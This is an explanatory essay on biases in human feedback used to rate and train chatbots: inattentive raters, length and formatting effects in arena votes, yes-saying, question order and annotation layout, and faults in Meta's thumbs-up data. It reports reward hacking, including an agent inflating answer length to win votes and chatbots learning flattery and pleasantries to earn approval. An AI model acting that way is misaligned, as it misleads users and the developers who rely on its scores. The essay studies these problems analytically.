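A user who picks model A 60% of the time may be fully attentive and the models close in quality (*p* = 0.6 and η = 1), or attentive users may always prefer A and this user may be guessing most of the time (*p* = 1 and η = 0.2). The formula gives 60% in both cases, so we can't tell which explanation is right by collecting more choices from that user.

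Cai and Li mostly avoid the problem by assuming that the developer knows how often attentive users prefer the better model, perhaps because experts have judged a few dozen comparisons. The method also requires a real difference in quality between the models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, though removing the users who were actually inattentive would have raised it to 67%.

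The main version of Cai and Li's algorithm also assumes that attentive users all prefer the better model equally often. This is a problem for learning values because the algorithm can mistake a minority opinion for inattention. Suppose most attentive users choose the better model 80% of the time, but one careful user likes the other model's blunt style and chooses each model half the time. The algorithm estimates her attentiveness at about 0, and the developer discards her choices. Cai and Li suggest estimating the preference separately for different groups of users, which helps if the developer's groups match the differences in taste.

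A fixed score for each user is also a simplification. Zhang and Conrad found that 65% of the people who sped most in the first half of the survey were still in the top quarter for speeding in the second half. But *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents* (Greszki, Meyer and Schoen, 2015) found in nine online surveys that the same person's behaviour varied considerably during a survey. The analyst might rush before noon and choose carefully in the afternoon. Cai and Li acknowledge that people may pay less attention to long answers, and propose estimating attentiveness for each choice as a future improvement.

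### Guesses and shortcuts

Random guesses make a preference look weaker, but on average they leave the better answer ahead. By chance, they can still change the ranking, especially when models are close or have few votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models it followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, and they are hard to spot because careful people also disagree. In the same paper, four committed students judged essay-like answers on specific criteria with no time limit, and their agreement was very low.

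Shortcuts distort the results more than random guesses do because they all favor the same kind of answer. Suppose 30% of users always pick the longer answer, B, and the other 70% choose carefully. If 70% of the careful users prefer A, then A gets 49% of all votes (70% of 70%) and B gets 51%. B wins even though most careful users prefer A, and collecting more votes wouldn't fix this. If the 30% had tossed coins instead, A would have won by 64% to 36%. If A had been the longer answer, it would have won by 79% to 21%, which exaggerates its lead.

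Cai and Li's filter flags people who seem to be guessing, so it can miss people who always pick the longer answer. If the better model also writes longer answers, these people will choose it every time and look attentive. The filter would keep them and could discard careful users who sometimes prefer the shorter answer.

### Length and formatting in public comparisons

In public comparisons, longer answers win more often. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

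The preference for longer answers doesn't mean that the voters were lazy. It remained after the researchers tried to exclude hasty votes, removing 394 of the 1,685 partly by checking whether people had time to read both answers. Some of the short answers may also have been poor. The lowest-rated assistant gave answers of fewer than 150 characters about a fifth of the time, and a reader could reasonably want more than that.

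Formatting matters too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 French votes on Compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government. After they allowed for which models were competing, having more bold text by a typical amount (one standard deviation) went with 19% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into one of about 54% to 46%. The figure fell to 11% when they also allowed for length and language, because long answers tend to contain more bold text.

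Bold text is visible at a glance, so people may use it as a shortcut when choosing between answers. In an analysis of formatting alone, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message and 7% higher odds when they had exchanged several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have read more, but users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Answers with a more varied vocabulary also won more often, with 17% higher odds for a typical difference, and this hardly depended on conversation length. Voters have to read to notice vocabulary, which suggests that many of them did read, unless varied vocabulary is a sign of something else they liked.

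### How well does adjusting for style work?

Rankings can correct for style by giving each model a score and adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma d)}}$$

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference seems to affect votes. The same method works for bold text and lists. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which means the formula's total is about 0.41. If A's extra length contributes 0.5 to that total, A's score must be 0.09 below B's. The adjusted ranking therefore puts B ahead, predicting that A would win only 48% of the time if the answers were equally long.

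Such adjustments can change results substantially. In RSI Arena, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best of the agents' assistants by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterwards. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

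It is less clear that the adjusted rankings are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with seven capability tests that don't depend on people's votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly weakened the rankings' agreement with all seven, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance. For the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation went from 0.72 to 0.70. These tests don't measure everything users want, but the results provide no evidence that most of what the adjustment removed was bias.

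The formula makes the same adjustment whatever people's reason for preferring the longer answer. This removes a bias if they used length as a shortcut, but penalises a real improvement if the longer answer was more complete or the bold text made it easier to follow. On Compar:IA, extra length affected preferences much more between short answers than between long ones. We would expect this if length often meant completeness, though using length as a shortcut could produce the same pattern.

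The agents in RSI Arena faced the same ambiguity when they received the votes on their assistants and had three more days to improve them. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its assistant to write more. The assistant that had come last increased its median answer from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508 and nearly caught up with NVIDIA's, even after adjustment for style. Its answers may have become more useful, but its benchmark scores barely changed. A developer would have to show people the same content in different styles to tell whether they were voting for usefulness or style.

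### Are users more careful than survey respondents?

Satisficing is probably less of a problem in AI products than in surveys. Krosnick's theory is largely about people who have agreed to answer a long series of questions and get tired. An in-app response is usually to one short question, and users who don't want to think about it can often ignore it. This leads to nonresponse but should reduce careless answers.

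Users also know their own requests better than annotators do. Our analyst, for instance, knows that the report is for a manager who hates long tables. Cai and Li don't test how much this knowledge helps.

The attention checks in RSI Arena offer some support for this defence. Some comparisons included an off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Since someone tossing a coin would fail about half of them, two failures suggest that only about 4% of the votes were coin tosses. But many of these voters had come to the site to compare models, not to finish work by a deadline. The checks also don't detect voters who pick the longer of two sensible answers.

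The defence is more convincing for a thumbs up than for comparison mode. Someone who rates a single answer has usually read it already, whereas comparison mode requires extra reading, however short the question is. People may also know what they want but be unable to tell which answer provides it. The analyst can judge whether the explanation is clear, but she may not notice that one query counts some sales twice.

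Caring about a subject doesn't always make people answer more carefully. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to distinguish more than other adults between the qualities they wanted in a child, since the question mattered more to parents, but they didn't.

### Response time as a sign of effort

A product can easily record how long a user takes to choose. Zhang and Conrad put college students' typical reading speed at about 0.2 seconds per word, so reading the analyst's two answers would take about two minutes. If she chooses after ten seconds, she almost certainly hasn't read both.

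A user who chooses between two answers in ten seconds may still have chosen well. That is enough time to notice that one answer is in the wrong language or has a mistake in its first line. Zhang and Conrad point out that quick answers to opinion questions often come from people with settled views, and that in one study of factual questions the slower answers were more often wrong. A long delay doesn't prove that the user was careful either. A thumbs up given an hour after the answer appeared could come from someone who had tested it thoroughly or from someone who had just returned to the tab.

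The cutoff also affects whose opinions count. At 0.3 seconds per word, a fast reader can read every word and still count as speeding. In the Dutch survey, over 40% of people aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with fewer than 5% of those aged 65 and over. A developer who removed all persistent speeders would lose a much larger share of younger people than of older people, including any who were just faster readers.

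Response time is therefore better for finding choices to review than for deciding which to delete. A developer could learn more by asking a random half of users to take their time. If their choices differed from the other half's, haste was probably affecting the results. Conrad and colleagues found that asking people to slow down didn't noticeably increase the number who quit, but their respondents were already taking a survey. Users in the middle of a task might just close the box, so the developer would also have to check that the request hadn't changed who answered.

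## Do people approve simply because approving is easy?

Saying yes is one of the quickest ways to deal with a question, and many survey respondents do it too often. Krosnick defines acquiescence as the tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, regardless of its content. By this definition, a user who says yes to "Was this helpful?" only because the answer was friendly isn't acquiescing, because they would have said no to a curt one. An acquiescent user would say yes to both "Was this helpful?" and "Was this unhelpful?"

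### Why people say yes

Many psychologists attribute yes-saying to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists to deference towards interviewers of higher social status. Krosnick thinks low effort explains more of the evidence.

Suppose a chatbot plans a weekend in Lisbon for someone and later asks whether the plan was helpful. People usually look for reasons to agree with a statement before they look for reasons to disagree. The user remembers a good restaurant and says yes before she remembers that the plan also sent her to a closed museum. Someone making even less effort would say yes to be polite, without thinking about the plan at all.

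People acquiesce more when questions are hard, when they are tired and if they don't like to think, which fits the low-effort explanation. But they don't acquiesce more on topics that matter little to them, which doesn't fit that explanation. Sociable and cooperative people also acquiesce more, though these links are weak, and about half of the studies that looked for a link with low social status didn't find one. The habit is only partly a lasting trait. How much people acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 with how much they do so a month later, but at only about 0.35 after four years.

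### How large is the effect?

Across ten studies that Krosnick reviewed, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. If yes-saying distorts both versions equally, the true figure is 47%, and yes-saying adds 5 points to the first version. Eight other studies suggest a larger effect, since an average of 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when they had to pick between two opposing ones. Fewer people say no to everything. In seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reverse, and 10% disagreed with both.

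*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2022) reports more recent experiments on political rumours and facts. Each statement had a reversed version, and people saw one of the two at random. In 52 of 53 cases, more people endorsed the original claim when that meant agreeing with it than when it meant disagreeing with the reverse. For example, 24% agreed that people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the reverse. The largest gaps exceeded 40 points. Paying people for correct answers didn't eliminate the effect. Gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the questions there concerned American rumours that people hadn't heard of, and people may say yes when they don't know.

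Inattentive or fraudulent survey respondents probably account for some of those gaps. In 2025, Hill and Roberts corrected an error in their education data, after which yes-saying appeared to be more common among educated people, contrary to older research. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the experiment on the original survey platform and on a panel with better-quality respondents. The average gap was about 12 points on the original platform and 5 on the better panel, where the link with education disappeared. They concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced that link.

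### Does this apply to in-app responses?

"Was this helpful?" with yes and no as the answers invites acquiescence. Krosnick reports acquiescence effects of similar size for yes/no and agree/disagree questions, although a general habit of yes-saying seems to influence yes/no answers less. Thumbs up and thumbs down buttons with no question attached give users no statement to agree with, and neither does a satisfaction scale like Claude Code's "How is Claude doing this session?" Asking users to agree or disagree with "I am satisfied with this session" would bring the problem back.

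People who tap thumbs up without being prompted have usually made a deliberate effort, since ignoring the buttons is even easier. They are more likely to approve just because it is easy when a rating box blocks the screen, or when they have agreed to rate every answer, as in the genomics study, which had a high response rate.

None of the experiments above measured yes-saying in ratings of AI answers, so its size there is unknown. The large share of thumbs up among Claude's ratings doesn't show how big it is, because satisfied users may be more numerous or more willing to respond. A product's developers could measure it by asking a random half of users "Was this helpful?" and the other half "Was this unhelpful?" They couldn't use language models in place of users, because *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish and found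 that, unlike people, they leaned towards "no".

### When yes-saying changes the winner

Suppose answer A truly helps 60% of users and answer B helps 50%, and 40% of the users who weren't helped say yes anyway. A gets 60% plus 40% of the remaining 40%, which makes 76%. B gets 50% plus 40% of the remaining 50%, which makes 70%. If *h* is the share of users an answer helps and *a* is the share of the others who say yes, then

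$$\text{score} = h + a(1-h) = a + (1-a)h$$

Yes-saying multiplies the gap between the answers by 1 − *a*. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A stays ahead. The developer needs a little over twice as many responses to detect the smaller gap. Anyone who takes 76% as the share of users that A helped will also be far too optimistic.

Now suppose B has a warmer tone, and 60% of the users it didn't help say yes. B's score rises to 80%, which is higher than A's. B would score higher than A if anything over 52% of those users said yes. That threshold is only about 12 points above the share of yes answers among users A didn't help, so a gap of that size is enough to cancel A's real advantage.

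Strictly speaking, the extra approval for B isn't acquiescence, because it depends on what the answer was like. But acquiescence can also differ between answers, since people acquiesce more when a question is hard. If A's mistakes are obvious and B's are hard to find in a long legal argument, more of the people B failed may say yes because they can't tell that the answer is wrong.

### Politeness, inflation and flattery

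B's warmth could earn extra approval because users feel they should be polite to it. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) studied whether people judge a computer more kindly when it asks for their opinion of it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the original experiment, first published in 1994. A computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. People then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who stayed gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved. There were only ten people in each group.

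Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both groups. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. She also raises the possibility that people now assume computers share data, and so were polite on both machines.

Chatbots are much more like people than desktop computers are, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that social rules will apply to them for this reason. This is an expectation, not a finding about ratings. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that people do thank chatbots, usually in their last message, but thanking a chatbot is very different from calling a useless answer helpful. A developer could test whether politeness affects ratings by having the chatbot itself ask some users for a rating and asking others on a separate page in the company's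 name.

Rating inflation is a different problem, familiar from taxi and holiday-rental apps. People may give ordinary service five stars because a lower rating could cost the driver or host money. Once most people do this, four stars looks like a complaint, and scores can rise without any improvement in service. Inflation is also distinct from nonresponse, as when dissatisfied eBay buyers leave no rating. A chatbot has no income to lose, so users have less reason to be generous. Their standards could still change, and a gradual rise in the share of thumbs up would look the same whether answers had improved or users had become easier to please.

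Users may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. This is almost the reverse of acquiescence, because the chatbot does the agreeing and the user's approval is sincere. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated characters that coach people, reports that users prefer computers that flatter them. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may say yes to "Was this helpful?" and no to "Was this unhelpful?" Reversing the question therefore wouldn't reveal the problem, as it would with a user who says yes to everything. Training on such approval can make a model sycophantic.

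### Would better questions help?

A product can reduce yes-saying by naming the quality being rated. Instead of "Was this helpful?", it could ask "How accurate was this answer?" and offer choices from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate". *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) describes this as an often proposed solution that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, has adopted. This kind of question contains no assertion to agree with and makes clear what the developer wants to know. But a user can still pick the top choice out of kindness, and many users can't judge accuracy.

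Another approach keeps the yes/no question but reverses it for a random half of users. Hill and Roberts average the results from the two versions to estimate the true figure. This works if yes-saying shifts both versions by the same amount, an assumption they acknowledge they haven't tested.

Suppose the false approval for answer A comes from 40% of all users, who say yes to everything, while the rest answer truthfully. Then 76% of users asked whether the answer was helpful say yes. Of those asked whether it was unhelpful, 64% say yes and 36% say no. The average of 76% and 36% is 56%, 4 points below the true 60%. Yes-saying added 16 points to the first figure but took 24 from the second, because more users were helped than not. A developer who knew that these users say yes to everything could recover the 60% exactly, but the two percentages alone don't show which assumption is right. Some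 users would also misread "unhelpful" and tap yes by mistake, which would look like yes-saying.

*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which yes-saying could badly distort the measured relationships between opinions and sometimes reverse them. The results also depended on whether the researchers balanced the statements and which statistical correction they used. A developer might want to know whether users who find a chatbot accurate also trust it, and would face the same problem if both questions invited a yes.

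A forced-choice question states both possibilities, as in "Did this solve your problem, or do you still need help?" Cruz and colleagues recommend giving people an explicit choice between opposing claims. However, Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice version of their questions and found no evidence that it worked better than their own method, though they had no record of people's true beliefs to check either method against. A forced choice can also be too narrow, since an answer might solve only half the problem.

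Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested ways to filter out bogus respondents, and measured acquiescence as the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Trap questions and an automated screening service both improved the data somewhat. Matching people to voter records made the results slightly worse, because it mostly removed genuine respondents, such as those who didn't want to give their name or address. If a chatbot's developers used a similar filter to remove users who approve of most answers, they could easily remove satisfied customers, since someone who approves of 10 answers out of 15 may just have received 10 good ones.

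### What comparison mode can and can't remove

Comparison mode gets rid of yes-saying because neither answer is the "yes". A user who would have called both answers helpful has to say which is better. In survey research, according to Krosnick, rankings are generally more reliable than separate ratings and tend to be more valid, although people find ratings quicker and more enjoyable. The advantage in validity disappeared when researchers removed people who had given everything the same rating, so it may come largely from making careless people distinguish between the options. They can still choose carelessly, for example by picking the longer answer.

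When a user compares two answers, their generosity raises both scores equally and doesn't affect which one wins, but a liking for agreement can change the result because it can raise only one score. If answer A scores 0.4 higher than answer B because it is more useful, and both agree with the user equally, A would win about 60% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. If only B agrees and that adds 0.8 to its score, B leads by 0.4 and wins about 60% instead.

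For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to confirm that a rent increase is illegal, and be shown two answers to choose between. One explains that the increase is probably lawful, and the other agrees with the tenant and offers to draft an angry letter. The two buttons are equally easy to press, and the tenant may read both answers carefully and still prefer the one that agrees.

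## How do timing, wording and layout change the answer?

The tenant might choose differently if asked which answer was more accurate, or if asked the original question a week later, after calling a lawyer. Survey researchers call this a context effect, meaning that the answer depends on the question's setting, wording, order or timing. People who try hard to answer well show context effects too, so this problem is separate from carelessness.

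### How context gets into a judgment

People usually answer from what comes to mind first rather than from everything they know, and a recent event or an earlier question can determine what that is. Bless and Schwarz (2010) distinguish two effects this information can have on a judgment. It can move the judgment in the same direction, which is called assimilation, as when thinking about a happy part of one's life raises one's rating of life as a whole. It can also move the judgment in the opposite direction, which is called contrast. A user who has just received a brilliant answer from a chatbot may rate the next one generously because she is still pleased, or harshly because it looks ordinary beside the last one.

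It is hard to predict whether an earlier question will shift a later rating toward the earlier answer or away from it. According to *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, a specific question can affect the answer to a general one that follows it. If a chatbot asks "Was the tone friendly?" and then "How good was this answer?", tone will probably count for more in the second rating. But people sometimes notice that something is influencing them. Schwarz and Bless (2007) explain that people may then try to correct for it, and if they have nothing else to go on, they just move their rating up or down. If they move it too far, the influence is reversed.

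Earlier questions may have little effect on life-satisfaction ratings, even when it's plausible that they influence what comes to mind. A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, cited by the blog Replication Index, found only a small effect, and the pattern varied between studies.

Both kinds of effect seem to occur among people who label data. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators in a condition meant to draw out their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 from the 44 annotators in the control group. The study is small, but the difference appeared among annotators with and without relevant experience. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a likely case of contrast. After scoring several very subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity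 scores.

People also treat the question and its options as clues to what the questioner wants. In conversation, people rarely ask the same thing twice, so someone who has just answered "Was this accurate?" may assume that "Was this helpful?" is about something else, such as clarity, and ignore accuracy when answering. A screen with only two buttons implies that one of the two responses must be better, while a third button for "both are bad" shows users that this is an acceptable opinion.

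### A classic experiment on question order

In 1979, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Among people who heard this question first, 60.7% said yes, compared with 48.1% of those who were first asked about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was about the same in either order, at 83% or 84%.

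Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples from 12 countries. In Gallup's US sample, support fell from 65.0% to 54.8% when the question came second. The drop was statistically significant in 12 of the 14 samples, where it ranged from 3 to 21 points. The exceptions were a second US sample, where support fell by about 5 points, and Japan, where it did not fall.

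Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may assume that the second question excludes the reason they have just discussed, or a very strong reason may make the other one look weak by comparison. Both explanations apply only if people find a likely defect a much more compelling reason than not wanting more children. But the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where that wasn't the case, so Stark and colleagues suspect that the effect has another cause there and perhaps elsewhere.

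Other order effects are larger. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters when they were asked this first. That rose to 73% among those who were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, probably because it then seemed fair to treat both sides alike.

### Do firmly held opinions resist?

Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested whether context sways only people who don't care much. They used 27 experiments, all in national telephone surveys of Americans between 1974 and 1984. Each experiment randomly split the sample in half and gave each half a different version of a question. Interviewers then asked people how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

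Holding a firm opinion barely reduced the effect. The effect was smaller among people with firmer opinions in 15 of the 31 tests and larger in the other 16. On average, its size differed by less than half a percentage point between the two groups.

In one experiment, half of the participants answered whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half answered whether it should "forbid" them. Among people who said they were very certain of their views, 31% would not allow the speeches, but only 14% would forbid them. Among people who found the issue difficult, 43% would not allow them and 25% would forbid them, so the gap was similar in both groups. Even users with definite views might therefore answer "Should we stop giving answers like this?" differently from "Should we keep giving answers like this?"

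The abortion experiment shows how easily a single test can mislead. When Krosnick and Schuman first divided people by how certain they were, the order effect was 28 points among the uncertain and 10 among the certain. In three repeats, the two groups were much closer, and in one of these the certain group showed the larger effect. Krosnick and Schuman put the first result down to chance.

In another experiment, interviewers asked whether oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. People chose "used up" more often when they heard it last. The share rose from 8% to 17% among those who were very certain, and from 29% to 47% among the rest. The odds of choosing it slightly more than doubled in both groups. The rise in percentage points was twice as large in the second group because the same change in odds moves a percentage near zero by fewer points. When people read the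 options instead, they tend to favour the first. People might therefore favour the second answer when a voice assistant reads two aloud, but the first when they see the same two on a screen.

The middle option was the exception. When a question about penalties for marijuana offered only "more strict" and "less strict", 15% of people without strong feelings volunteered that the penalties should stay as they were. When interviewers offered that answer, 38% chose it. Among people with strong feelings, the share rose only from 8% to 17%. Adding a "no preference" button to comparison mode would probably change the answers of users with weak preferences most. This is useful if the developer wants to identify those users.

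These results may not fully apply to choosing between two answers on a screen, because the questions were about public issues and people described the strength of their opinions after answering. The results still make it risky to assume that a developer could remove context effects by keeping only responses from users who seem sure.

### From the layout of a screen to a trained model

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of layout from people's labels to the model trained on them. They paid 917 Americans to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

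| Layout | Tweets labelled hate speech | Tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

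The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People may have chosen one label and moved on (satisficing), or seeing the two labels together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also always showed the hate speech button first, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the order reversed.

They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times. They tested the models on 750 unseen tweets, using the labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without a label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on the single-screen labels did worst on offensive language.

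Its predictions of offensive language also differed most from those of the other models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, its agreement with each of the other four was between 0.68 and 0.75, while they agreed with one another at between 0.86 and 0.90. Some disagreement would have arisen anyway because different people labelled the tweets in each layout, and the agreement among the other four shows roughly how much to expect. None of the hate speech models stood out in this way.

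The models did not each score best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, which suggests they had not simply learned the patterns specific to that layout. Some layouts produced test labels that were harder for every model to predict. So a developer who redesigns a rating screen could see a model's measured accuracy change even though the model hasn't changed.

A product that lets people explain a thumbs down faces the same design choice. It can put "inaccurate", "unhelpful" and "unsafe" on one screen or ask about each in turn. If users respond as the paid annotators did when judging tweets, the single screen would collect fewer complaints of each kind, and developers might mistake this for better answers. Users may respond differently, though, because they are judging answers to their own questions.

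An item's position in a long task also matters, though less. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that people became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), which includes this study, also reports an experiment in which people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported. A thumbs-down button that opens a form could discourage complaints in the same way, while thumbs up still takes a single tap.

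### Four faults in Meta's thumbs data

Kern and colleagues chose when each question appeared in their experiment. Users who tap an unprompted thumbs up choose the moment themselves, and the team behind Meta's character chatbots found that this misled its models. Nie and colleagues describe four faults in models that predicted users' reactions, but they don't say how large each one was.

Feedback often came late. Users ignored an early reply that asked for clarification, then gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer at the end. Suppose someone wants a week of dinner plans. If the chatbot answers at once, the plan gets a thumbs up 2% of the time. If it first asks about allergies, the question gets a thumbs up 0.1% of the time, but the better plan that follows gets one 4% of the time. Asking roughly doubles approval for the whole exchange, but a model that scores each reply separately will rate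 the question about twenty times lower than the immediate plan. Meta's reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so it couldn't credit a good question for the answer that followed. According to Nie and colleagues, the thumbs models came to favour long-winded replies over clarifying questions.

The second fault comes from the ends of chats. Users tended to give a thumbs up as they were leaving, when replies often contain thanks, compliments and wishes for a good night. The thumbs up may be for the whole conversation, but the label goes to the last reply, so the reward model learns that pleasantries earn approval. A chatbot trained on its scores has a reason to flatter people in the middle of a conversation too. (A model that Meta had earlier trained on hearts picked up a similar habit of saying "bye".)

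The third fault is that the ratio of positive to negative labels varies between kinds of conversation, so a model can predict labels from the kind of conversation alone. Suppose 80% of the labels in romantic role-play are positive, but only 40% of those in image generation are. If there are equally many of each, a model can be right 70% of the time by always predicting positive for role-play and negative for image generation. Such a model gives nearly the same score to every reply to a given message, because those replies all belong to the same kind of conversation. When it compares replies to different messages, it scores role-play replies too high.

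Meta had a related problem with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The team wanted to train its chatbot on messages it handled badly, so it looked for those with the lowest average scores. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. The team switched to messages whose possible replies got widely varying scores.

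The fourth fault is carry-over from earlier turns. The reward models gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed before the latest reply. If a user writes "haha, you're the best" and the chatbot's next reply is dull, the model may still predict a thumbs up. This could be assimilation, in which a good mood makes users rate the dull reply more kindly, or cheerful users may just tap more often. Either way, the prediction is a poor measure of the reply itself.

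Carry-over can affect the chatbot as well as the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversation. They therefore recommend cleaning up the conversations used for training as well as the reward.

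### Why Meta kept these signals out of reinforcement learning

The thumbs data were of some use. In a small study, predicted thumbs up and predicted continued conversation mostly favored the same chatbot versions as the annotator-based reward model. But a signal can rank existing versions well and still be a poor target for training. If compliments raise the score more easily than good answers do, reinforcement learning will teach the chatbot to compliment users. Rejection sampling, where Meta did use these signals, optimizes for them less strongly because it can only pick from replies that existing models have already written.

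Nie and colleagues give a second reason for this choice, the failure of version 12, which Meta tested in November 2024. Before the test, the team used reward models to compare its replies with the previous version's. The new reply scored higher 70.7% of the time for conversations from the public product, above the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time for conversations from internal testing. In the seven-day test on real users, engagement depth, which measures how much people used the chatbots if they used them at all, fell by 2.9%. The margin of error was 2.7 points, so the fall was probably real but may have been tiny. The share of people using the chatbots hardly changed.

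The evidence that training on thumbs made version 12 worse is thin. The 70.7% is a reward model's assessment of replies to public users' messages, not the share of users who approved. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They say the chatbot had learned to get high scores from a reward model in situations where those scores were unreliable. They cite the failure as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12 may have used them, but they do not explicitly say that thumbs were part of its reward.

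After version 12, the team decided that these win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The company's own results don't support such a precise limit. Version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2% with a win rate of 66.5% on public conversations, and version 14 raised it by 11.2% with a win rate of 68.1%. Version 12 differs more clearly in its win rate on internal conversations, the only one well below 50%. A large gap between the two settings may be a better warning sign than a high win rate in one of them, though one failure isn't enough to establish this.

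### What randomising can and can't do

Randomising the layout can stop a context effect from favouring one model. Suppose users would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time if position didn't matter, and that the left-hand position adds 0.4 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. A then wins 69% of the time if it is always on the left and 50% if it is always on the right. A developer who puts A on each side half the time gets an average of 59.6%, very close to 60%. Comparing the two halves also shows how large the position effect is, provided the product records which side each answer was on.

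A strong effect can still distort the results after the layout is randomised. If the left-hand position added 2 points instead of 0.4, A would win 92% of the time on the left and 17% on the right. The average would be 54%, which would make A's lead look less than half its real size.

When Meta trained a reward model to compare pairs of replies, it put the better one first or second at random so that the model couldn't learn to favour a position. When annotators chatted with two versions of the chat model side by side, Meta also picked at random which version's reply would continue the conversation, whichever one the annotator preferred. Otherwise the winner of an early round would have shaped the later ones.

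Randomising the order of items replaces a consistent error with a random one, which averages out over many responses but not over one or two. The Estonian annotators each saw the texts in a different random order. This kept any one text from always following a very subjective one, but it also meant that no two people judged a text in the same context, which may explain some of their disagreement.

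Randomisation also works only for things the developer controls. A product can ask about a randomly chosen reply, which would help with the first two of Meta's faults because it would ask about clarifying questions as often as goodbyes. But it can't randomise when someone taps thumbs up unprompted. Interrupting people at random moments may also change who answers.

Averaging answers across different wordings gives a number that is hard to interpret. Of the people who were very certain about speeches against democracy, 69% would allow them and 86% would not forbid them. The average is 77%, but no one asked a neutral question that produced it, and a third wording would change it again. Kern and colleagues found no clear winner among their five layouts and suggest collecting labels with several. That protects a model from the quirks of one layout, but the result is still an average over whichever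 layouts were chosen. If people partly construct their preferences when asked, they may have no answer that is independent of context.

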